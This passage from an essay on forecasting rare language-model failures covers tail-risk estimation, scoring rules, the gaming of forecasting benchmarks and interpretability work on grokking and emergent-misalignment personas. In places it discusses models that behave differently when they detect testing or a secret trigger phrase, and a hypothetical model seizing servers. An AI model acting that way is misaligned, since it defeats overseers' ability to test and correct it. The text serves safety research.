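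The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and are just more numerous. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries to it. The largest deployments in the experiments were also small enough that the researchers could have used them as tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and extending the pattern to depths that are hard to reach. Such a forecast can fail, because in summer many lakes are almost equally warm for the first several metres and then suddenly become much colder. The RSA-2048 model's behavior would change just as suddenly, and its ten worst ordinary queries would not help researchers predict what it does when given the two primes.

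Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a question with no intent to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They also asked five models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. The single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, both for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen2.5-7B. Over 10,000 attempts, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. But risk across a set of questions was more predictable than risk on any one of them. From estimates on one set, they could forecast the average and highest risk on questions they hadn't used.

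They used importance sampling to make these estimates practical. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.0002 under the real model and 0.2 under the altered one counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer each time it appears. This method needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as asking the real model repeatedly.

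OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested forecasts of a model's behaviour against real use. To make the forecasts, researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded forecasts of how often it would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Across these forecasts and others they reconstructed for earlier models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, although some errors were roughly ten times larger.

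This is close to the method Hubinger objected to, since the researchers ran the model and counted. It does help with the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests and 5.4% of the real ones, so it apparently couldn't tell them apart. But old conversations don't include opportunities that depend on the new model's greater capability or new tools. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it.

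### Average and worst cases

Average accuracy is nearly useless for judging forecasts of very rare failures. Suppose one answer in a million is catastrophic, and a forecaster gives every answer zero probability of being catastrophic. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.000001, which is almost perfect, yet a model answering a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand catastrophic answers daily that the forecaster had called impossible.

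Parulekar and Liu (2026) look for a better score in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. One existing option is the Itakura–Saito loss, which equals q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the forecast. The table compares this loss with squared error when the true probability is one in a million. Squared error is the amount a wrong forecast adds to the expected Brier score.

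| Forecast | Squared error | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 × 10⁻¹² | Infinite |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.81 × 10⁻¹² | 6.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 × 10⁻¹² | 1.4 |

Squared error penalizes a tenfold overestimate a hundred times more than a tenfold underestimate, but if the failure being forecast is a disaster, underestimating it is the worse mistake. The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more, but its penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite, so scores can't be averaged. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of scores that keeps this penalty finite and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. Like the Brier score, these scores reward honest forecasts. When Parulekar and Liu compared ways of estimating rare events in small language models, the best method depended on how much more underestimates were penalized. A method that tended to overestimate could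 win when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, but lose when the two kinds of error counted about equally.

A better scoring rule still doesn't help with inputs outside the distribution the forecaster was scored on. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. In a comment under his original post, Hubinger argued that a test of understanding should rest on worst-case guarantees and not be tied to any narrow distribution, because otherwise it would have much the same weakness as testing behaviour.

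None of the forecasts described here provides such a guarantee, because a guarantee covers every possible input and no number of successful forecasts can prove that. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of n randomly chosen queries, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. Developers can search for the most harmful prompts, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search can miss real failures and can also find ones so rare that they would never come up.

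How much this matters depends on whether a failure can be corrected. If a model sometimes flatters its users, the developer can notice and retrain it, so a good forecast of how often this happens on average is useful. If a model takes over the servers it manages, the developer may be unable to correct it after even one occurrence.

A benchmark could at least measure how quickly forecasting skill declines as cases become less familiar. Forecasters might study the results of fine-tuning on bad medical advice, then predict the results for other bad advice, for insecure code and for reinforcement learning. If their skill disappeared by the time they reached insecure code, nobody should trust their forecasts about cases that can't be tested. If it lasted through all three, their forecasts would deserve somewhat more trust, though not about a model that behaves differently when it detects that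 nobody can check.

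## How a forecasting benchmark could be gamed

Suppose a research funder sets up a benchmark of fine-tuning forecasts. Each forecaster gets a description of a model and a dataset, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make it broadly misaligned. The funder then runs the training and publishes everyone's skill scores. These scores might be a fair guide to who understands generalization until grants or permission to release a model depend on them. People will then look for the easiest way to raise their scores.

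### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law extends this to any measure that becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. The funder's goal is understanding, which it measures with the skill score.

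Regressional effects arise because the measure is imperfect, so picking the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Suppose that 100 teams enter the benchmark, and that understanding alone would give them an average skill of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Luck and other irrelevant factors add random error with the same standard deviation. The best team will typically score about 0.48, but its understanding accounts for only about 0.39. More questions would reduce the effect of luck, but any imperfect measure has this problem to some degree. The problem is fairly mild, since the winner probably still understands more than the average team.

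Extremal effects appear when people pursue scores so high that they fall outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. Among researchers who forecast from their own reading, those with a skill of 0.4 may well understand more than those with 0.2. But a program that reaches a skill of 0.8 after training on 100,000 past runs doesn't necessarily understand more than they do.

A causal effect occurs when someone raises the score by acting on something other than the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Similarly, forecasters could take a course in stating probabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a better Brier score in Chen and colleagues' test if it had been better calibrated, even if it had known nothing more about fine-tuning.

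Adversarial effects involve people whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, British officials paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a company that needs a good score to release its model might fill the benchmark with runs whose results it already knows.

Forecasters can therefore weaken the benchmark without doing anything dishonest, which makes it hard to separate cheating from skill.

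### Ways to raise the score

The simplest way to game the benchmark is to learn base rates. Suppose it has 200 runs. Half use datasets of bad advice, and 70 of these produce broad misalignment. The other half use harmless data, and two of these produce it. A forecaster who says 70% for every bad-advice dataset and 2% for every harmless one gets a Brier score of 0.115. Always giving the overall rate of 36% would get 0.230, so the forecaster has a skill score of 0.50 relative to that baseline while using only two base rates.

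Using base rates isn't cheating, and a developer who ignored them would forecast badly. But the funder should measure skill against the two-row table, so that forecasters get credit only for what they add to it. The choice of score matters too. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which language models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives

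F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

With p = 0.527, this is 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

A forecaster might also learn base rates from details that seem irrelevant, such as that methods from famous laboratories usually win. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to their descriptions of losing methods and found that their system's accuracy held up. They also fine-tuned the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same examples as GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. An easy shortcut would probably have helped the weaker model more.

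A language model may also have read about the run it is asked to forecast. It is legitimate to use the fact that training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o when forecasting a similar run, but repeating the known result of the same run isn't forecasting. This can happen unintentionally, because developers often don't know everything in a model's training data. One check is to remove the details that would let a model recognize a run. Zhao and colleagues did this for runs that individual users had uploaded to a public website, and the forecasting errors changed by at most 4%. Recall probably contributed little there, although a model is also less likely to remember obscure runs than famous ones.

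Another method is to run a scaled-down version of the experiment, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model on the same data. This is good engineering, and scaling laws are a careful version of it. It is cheating only if the rules forbid it or if the forecaster runs the actual experiment. Knowing when to trust a scaled-down version may also take some understanding. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not misalign most of the open models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so a forecaster who tried the dataset on a small one might well have predicted that GPT-4o would not become misaligned.

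Forecasters can also improve their scores by answering only easy questions. In the 200-run benchmark, a forecaster who answered only the questions about harmless data would get a Brier score of about 0.02 by always saying 2%. Knowing which questions one can answer is useful, but comparing that score with the score of someone who answered everything is misleading. Organisers can also choose easy questions unintentionally. Claude Opus 5's skill was 0.65 on loss curves from well-documented projects but 0.31 on runs from individual users, which often had sparse and noisy records. The skill of LC-PFN, a curve-only method, fell from 0.62 to 0.07. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their main test sets probably overstate how well forecasters would do on typical runs.

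Finally, developers can make the model itself easier to predict. Turner's proposal would require developers to predict a model's next-token probabilities to within a fixed error. In a forum discussion of the proposal, a commenter suggested that a developer could add a term to the training loss that pushes the model towards matching how often each word follows another. The developer could then predict the model from a table of word pairs. The model would probably perform worse, but the developer could make the term only as strong as needed to pass.

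A more predictable model could be an improvement if it is also predictable in the situations people worry about. But matching word-pair statistics on test prompts doesn't show that it is. Another commenter compared the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran more cleanly when their software detected a test. A developer could train a model to be simple and easy to predict unless its prompt contains a secret phrase. The proposed test also had no rule against a developer accurately predicting that its model would do harm.

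Comparing the developer's forecasts with a baseline would expose the word-pair trick, because the scorer could use the same table as the baseline and find that the developer's forecasts are no better. It would also catch a company that mixed so much harmless data into every fine-tuning set that models barely changed. The company could correctly forecast "no misalignment" every time, but its skill relative to the baseline would be close to zero. The word-pair trick would be harder to detect if the developer trained the model to imitate a small private model instead of a table, because the scorer wouldn't have that private model to use as a baseline.

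Chan points out that a developer that runs its own tests could also change the results to match its forecasts. That is cheating, and the remedy is to have someone else run the tests.

### Would it mostly measure general ability?

Even if nobody games the benchmark, the ranking might mostly show which AI systems are most capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a way to check benchmarks for this:

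1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and science questions, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between the models, and called it the capabilities score. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark.

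The correlation was 0.81 for a truthfulness benchmark and 0.82 for one on ethics knowledge. It was −0.67 for a sycophancy test, so more capable models tended to flatter users more. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other.

In their results for language models answering exam questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with plain accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had a correlation of only 0.201. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and models differ much more in that ability than in calibration. If the funder's benchmark behaves the same way, a Brier ranking of AI forecasters will mostly reflect how much they know. Reporting calibration separately would help, although even a forecaster that always gives the same probability can be well calibrated.

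Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.68. The relationship was weaker in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), where 30 models forecast events in the strategy game Freeciv and the correlation between forecasting accuracy and a general capability index was 0.48.

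Later work gives reason for caution about such correlations. Wang and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, had a correlation of 0.71 with one measure of accuracy on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that models correctly called safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety scores, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it vanished when they tested 18. When they drew random groups of seven from those 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A study of a few leading models therefore couldn't settle whether a forecasting benchmark tracks general ability.

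In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as much as benchmarks of the same ability did. Benchmarks of the same safety property often agreed only weakly. One widely used bias test produced model rankings closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias tests. A benchmark named for something specific can still measure something general. To show that a fine-tuning benchmark measures knowledge of fine-tuning, the funder would want its results to agree more with other tests of that knowledge than with exam scores.

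There is some evidence that forecasting training runs takes more than general ability. Wen and colleagues' system did much better than chance only after fine-tuning on past results. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 2 billion parameters on fewer than 1,000 past runs, and it forecast loss curves about as well as Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model. But this specialised ability may be limited to familiar patterns. On reward curves, none of the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained this way did better than a forecast that repeated the last value.

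If benchmark scores correlated strongly with general ability, a high score would give little information beyond an ordinary exam score. That wouldn't prove the benchmark useless, since more capable systems may really understand training better.

### Defences and their costs

Freezing the test set prevents organisers from changing the questions after seeing the scores. Before testing any model, Zhao and colleagues recorded a content hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, for each of their main test sets. This takes little effort, but it makes mistakes awkward to fix, and mistakes are common. In the first round of cross-checks on Wen and colleagues' test set, reviewers found wrong labels in about 11% of the examples they sampled. Freezing also doesn't prevent recall of results that are already public, which becomes a bigger problem as people discuss a fixed set of questions.

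Holding out whole families of related runs also helps. Runs from the same sweep are so similar that a forecaster trained on some of them can estimate the others' results. Zhao and colleagues retrained NCPL, a program that predicts losses from numerical settings, and its skill was 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep but 0.28 when it didn't. Holding out families leaves less training data and requires a lot of record-keeping, and the boundaries of a family are hard to define. Even after the researchers removed every test sweep, 462 of the 918 runs in one of their training pools still had some looser connection to a test run. They also found 22 runs with more direct links in other pools, though removing those changed the skill of their small models by at most 0.022. With a commercial language model, only the company that built it can hold anything out of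 its training data.

Asking about runs that nobody has performed yet is the only sure protection against recall. Wen and colleagues came close by testing on recent methods and limiting their search tool to papers from before June 2024. But new runs take time and computing power, so the benchmark will have fewer questions and its scores will depend more on luck. Forecasters can also use base rates and low-compute copies of a run as effectively for future runs as for past ones. ForecastBench-Sim avoids the delay by continuing a simulated game and scoring the forecasts immediately. Questions about training small networks could be scored similarly quickly, but small networks are poorly suited to studying effects that appear mainly in large models.

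Paired runs that differ in one factor are the best defence against forecasters relying on base rates, because both runs involve the same model and nearly the same data. Lee and colleagues do this in their simulated worlds by copying a saved game, changing a civilization's government or giving it 500 gold, and scoring forecasts about the altered world. They also tested a placebo, a question worded as if something had changed when nothing had, and Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely moved. A fine-tuning benchmark would need placebos too, and both helpful and harmful changes. Otherwise a forecaster could score well by assuming that any described change makes things worse, as in the 36 pairs from Zhao and colleagues, which all tested the same harmful change. Pairs need at least twice as many runs, and more if the funder repeats each one with several random seeds. Paired runs also don't test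 how well forecasters predict the combined effect of several changes.

The funder could limit how much computing power forecasters may use, which would rule out the most accurate copies. To enforce the limit, the funder would have to watch the forecasters, as Chan proposes, or run their programs without internet access, as the organisers of the 2020 contest on the generalization gap did. The limit would also ban methods that developers would sensibly use. A less wasteful option is to collect forecasts at several levels of computing power and report how skill rises with computing power. That would show who can forecast well without nearly repeating the experiment. But the limit applies only to work done during the contest, so it doesn't count the enormous amount of computing power already used to train a language model.

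Grading the reasons behind forecasts, as Chan suggests, is the most direct way to look for understanding, but forecasters could game the grades too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how an automatic judge might learn that longer answers are usually better, so that selecting answers by its score would make them longer but no better. Forecasters could pad their reasons in the same way. Human experts would be harder to fool but slow and expensive, and they might prefer reasons that match their own views. Grading reasons would also count against Wen and colleagues' best forecaster, which gives none.

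A better use of reasons may be to turn them into more forecasts. Suppose a forecaster expects insecure code to cause misalignment because the answers seem to reveal bad intent. They should expect less misalignment if the user asks for insecure code for a class. The funder could ask for a forecast of that run too, without announcing its follow-up questions in advance. Checking each reason requires an extra run, and a forecaster could still answer the follow-up correctly from memory or by guessing.

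### Gamed benchmarks can still help

Some distortion is probably unavoidable, as Manheim (2020) argues about metrics in general in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, but the harm it does can vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that frequent, very large differences between the measure and the goal favour the strong form. If forecasters mostly gain a few points by learning base rates, the funder wastes some money. If regulators occasionally rely on high scores to trust a developer whose model recognizes tests, the benchmark could do more harm than having none.

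ImageNet is a benchmark that people gamed but that still did a lot of good. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year to classify its photographs. In 2015, the organisers banned a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used many accounts to test its programs on the hidden images far more often than the rules allowed. But over the life of the contest, the best entry's error rate fell from about 28% to about 2%. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these, but even after years of competition on the old photographs, the programs that had done best on them generally did best on the new ones too.

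A forecasting benchmark could have a history similar to ImageNet's. If forecasters ranked in roughly the same order on fresh runs each year, developers could use the rankings to choose whom to consult, regardless of how the forecasters made their predictions. But ImageNet's organisers wanted accurate image classifiers and measured accuracy, whereas the funder wants understanding, for which ImageNet is a less encouraging precedent. In 2016, while image classifiers were improving quickly, Zhang and colleagues showed that existing theory couldn't explain why such networks generalized.

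## Mechanistic explanation as the target

Some researchers would rather look inside a trained network and explain its behaviour mechanistically than score forecasts of what it will do. In the file-deletion example, looking at two weights was enough to tell apart two networks that behaved identically on the training data. But language models have billions of weights, and the most complete explanations so far are of much smaller networks.

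### A network that learned to add

In grokking, a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new data for a long time, and then quickly improves until it gets nearly all the new data right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains one case in detail.

Researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but it started to do well on the other pairs only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

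The researchers found in the weights that the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. It then uses the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum to combine a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

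Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and one would probably not have been enough. With k = 14 alone, an answer too large by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores only about 1.4.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues altered the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. The explanation could have failed these checks, so the researchers still relied on prediction to judge the mechanism. They predicted what would happen to a finished network if they changed its parts, whereas a benchmark of training forecasts tests predictions about what training will produce.

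They also used the explanation to define two measures of progress during training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in the output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they remove only those five. Removing a few frequencies hardly changes the loss of a network that has memorized its answers, but greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the circle.

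| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Falls suddenly |

The network had therefore been learning the general method for thousands of epochs before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized.

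### What the explanation could have forecast

Nanda and colleagues explained the jump after it had happened. They found the key frequencies in the finished network and then applied their measures to earlier stages of training, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as the usual procedure. A different random seed can lead to different frequencies, so nobody could calculate restricted loss this way during a new run. The researchers also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing them in advance. But this concentration rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. They acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come.

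Later work used the explanation to make predictions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, started from the idea that two circuits, parts of the network that each carry out some computation, compete during training. One memorizes and the other generalizes. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, but the generalizing circuit needs no change when the training set grows. Since weight decay penalizes large weights, it should favour memorizing below some critical number of examples and generalizing above it.

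This led them to predict that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing, and lose its accuracy on new pairs, if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. They called this "ungrokking", and as far as they knew, nobody had reported it before. They also predicted that the loss of accuracy would be sudden as the training set shrank, and that the final accuracy wouldn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. Their experiments confirmed all three predictions. A forecaster who had studied only past training curves would have had no examples of ungrokking to learn from, so this is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can improve forecasts.

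Their other new prediction was that a network near the critical number might settle at middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, but this adds little support because the theory also allowed one circuit to win outright. The theory relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes happens without it, and it doesn't explain why the generalizing circuit takes longer to learn.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes between which circuit a trained network uses and why training produces that circuit. The second question matters more for forecasting. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) partly answers it for two-layer networks, where frequencies compete within each neuron and the initial weights determine which one dominates. In principle, someone could use this to predict a network's frequencies before training it.

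Researchers can also detect the method in networks that haven't generalized. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on addition with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.4%. The researchers read the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealized networks, which were 95.8% accurate. A behavioural test of the original networks would have found nothing promising. But the researchers knew what kind of wave to look for and supplied its ideal form, so part of the success came from an explanation they already had.

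### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Every modular addition problem has one right answer, and mathematicians already knew the trigonometry behind the network's method. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain mechanistically, because nobody knows in advance what "becoming broadly misaligned" should look like inside a language model.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.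 Ten had strong effects. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona", based on the kinds of text that activate it. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

Other researchers have found similar features in open models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) studied four such models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Adding individual features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

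These results suggest where the broad behaviour comes from, but they don't explain why training uses the persona instead of teaching the model to give bad advice on one subject. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* proposes that the general solution is easier to learn. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, it scores better on efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if small changes to the weights reduce the loss a lot, and stable if disturbing the weights slightly doesn't undo the gain. This proposal resembles the explanation of grokking, in which training also favours the solution that needs smaller weights. It is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' failure to find less misaligned solutions by changing the learning schedule. But researchers have to find both solutions before they can compare them this way, so they can use the comparison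 more easily to explain known results than to predict new ones.

The most detailed causal tests come from one independent researcher working with one 14-billion-parameter model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the persona before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The directions of this difference were similar for four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations or added them, and did the same with random directions for comparison.

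| Change to the activations | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% misaligned |
| Removed after fine-tuning | 36% less misalignment | Almost no change |
| Added to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment |

This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but in the first row, removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character, in which case the result is weaker evidence about why a narrow lesson generalizes. Nadaf notes that the experiment that could distinguish these possibilities has not yet been done.

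### Persona vectors as forecasters

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, is the clearest attempt to use an internal direction as a forecasting tool. The method has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to show a trait, such as being evil, and separately prompt it to suppress that trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the persona vector as the contrast between the activations in the two cases.
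2. Before fine-tuning, have the model read the answers in the training data, and measure how far its activations point along the vector. This measurement is called a projection.
3. Flag datasets with high projections as likely to strengthen the trait.

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 7) when the model is told to be evil and (2, 3) when it is told not to be. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the vector (0.6, 0.8). If a training answer has activations of (4, 6), its projection onto this vector is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2. The subject of the question also affects this number, so it helps to subtract the projection of the model's own answer to the same question. If that answer has activations of (3, 2), its projection is 3.4, and the difference is 3.8. A dataset full of such training answers should push the model towards the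 trait, while one whose average difference is near zero should not.

According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the Anthropic researchers found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning had moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. This supports the idea that the vector tracks the trait, but it isn't a forecast, because both measurements come after fine-tuning. The forecast comes from projecting the training data onto the vector before fine-tuning, and it should be judged by whether it identifies harmful datasets. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers also showed that it can do this. The paper's own method combines such vectors with an estimate of how each training example changes the model's weights, and is more accurate, which suggests that the projection alone misses something.

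Anthropic found that fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more evil, although a person would see nothing evil in a wrong calculation. This data would make a good test of the projections. A fair benchmark would compare them with a simple baseline, such as asking a language model to read the data and guess its effect. Both would probably do equally well on obviously malicious data. If the projections also picked out the mathematics data and the baseline didn't, looking inside the model would have revealed something that reading the data couldn't.

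The vectors seem to be stable enough for this use. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished model. A more basic limitation is that someone has to choose the traits. A vector for evil won't detect a change that nobody thought to look for, and the survey on emergent misalignment suggests that researchers don't always think of the right traits.

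### Forecasts of new cases

The other internal accounts have a mixed record. Wang and colleagues report that they could sometimes tell from the toxic persona feature that a training procedure was causing misalignment before their tests of the model's answers showed it. This early warning is useful, but they measured the feature in models that had already undergone some of the training, which is similar to forecasting a loss curve from the first part of a run.

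Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned a model's answers to different questions would be afterwards. On questions they hadn't used to fit the prediction, the activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation. This shows which questions fine-tuning on a given dataset will affect most, but not which datasets are dangerous.

Nadaf's forecast has the same weakness. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would shift the model's preference from aligned to misaligned answers on 75 groups of questions. These predictions had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over up to 375 steps. Most of this correlation arose because some questions are easier to shift than others, whatever the training data. The first step on harmless conversations pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step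 on insecure code did. When the fine-tuned models answered questions freely, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the same code presented as educational. The high correlation would have been little help to someone choosing between these two datasets.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why forecasts based on the first training step can fail. The curvature of the loss can turn later steps towards the directions on which a model's alignment depends, even if the first step barely affects those directions.

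A forecast based on the content of the training data can also fail because of the data's form. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers made from the same content did. Zhang and colleagues, however, got broad misalignment from human-written chemistry questions and answers from a public website. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. The persona account doesn't obviously explain why good chemistry answers should bring out a malicious character.

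Some internal signs of misalignment have proved unreliable in new conditions. Earlier researchers had seen the weights suddenly change direction during fine-tuning and linked this to the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn when they first trained their model on risky financial advice, but not when they switched to safe advice or back again. The switch to safe advice changed the model's behaviour within 40 examples, so anyone watching for the turn would have missed that change.

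Rival accounts of the mechanism can at least lead to different predictions. On one account, the model treats bad advice as evidence about the character of whoever wrote it. On another, broad misalignment is a by-product of weight changes that serve the narrow task. Nadaf points out that these accounts imply different results when the same amount of bad data covers four subjects instead of one. The first implies more misalignment, because more variety is better evidence of a bad character, while the second implies that the effect should be diluted. The results favoured the first account on the measure Nadaf had chosen beforehand, which counts only how likely the model is to give misaligned answers. But one of the two main comparisons reversed on a fuller measure that also counts aligned answers, and the difference in the models' actual answers was too uncertain to show which account was right.

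### Is a mechanism worth more than an accurate forecast?

The main argument for preferring mechanistic explanations is that they support intervention. With a perfectly accurate forecast, a developer would know that a dataset will misalign a model but would still have to decide what to change. Knowing that a persona feature causes the behaviour suggests something to try. Woodward's account ties explanation to what would happen under interventions. On that account, Nadaf's removal and addition experiments are the right kind of evidence, even if the same work is poor at forecasting which dataset is worse.

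Access to a model's internals also allows tests that observing its ordinary behaviour can't replace. Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona directions, then added those directions back to its activations at increasing strength. Misaligned preferences appeared at the same added strength as in the unedited model, so the edit hadn't made the model more resistant to the directions.

The second argument is that someone who knows a mechanism can tell when a pattern will break. Someone who had only an archive of grokking runs would probably expect a network to keep generalizing once it starts. Varma and colleagues could explain why this would stop with less data, and roughly how.

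The reply is that these arguments apply only to correct mechanistic explanations, and it is easy to be wrong about how a network works. When researchers first studied networks that had learned modular multiplication, they saw a mixture of all frequencies and concluded that the method was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they used the wrong mathematical tool. Every nonzero remainder after dividing by a prime corresponds to a power of one suitable number, so multiplying remainders means adding exponents. For example, when dividing by 7, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so the product of 2 and 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Reordering the numbers by exponent revealed the same kind of method that networks use for addition.

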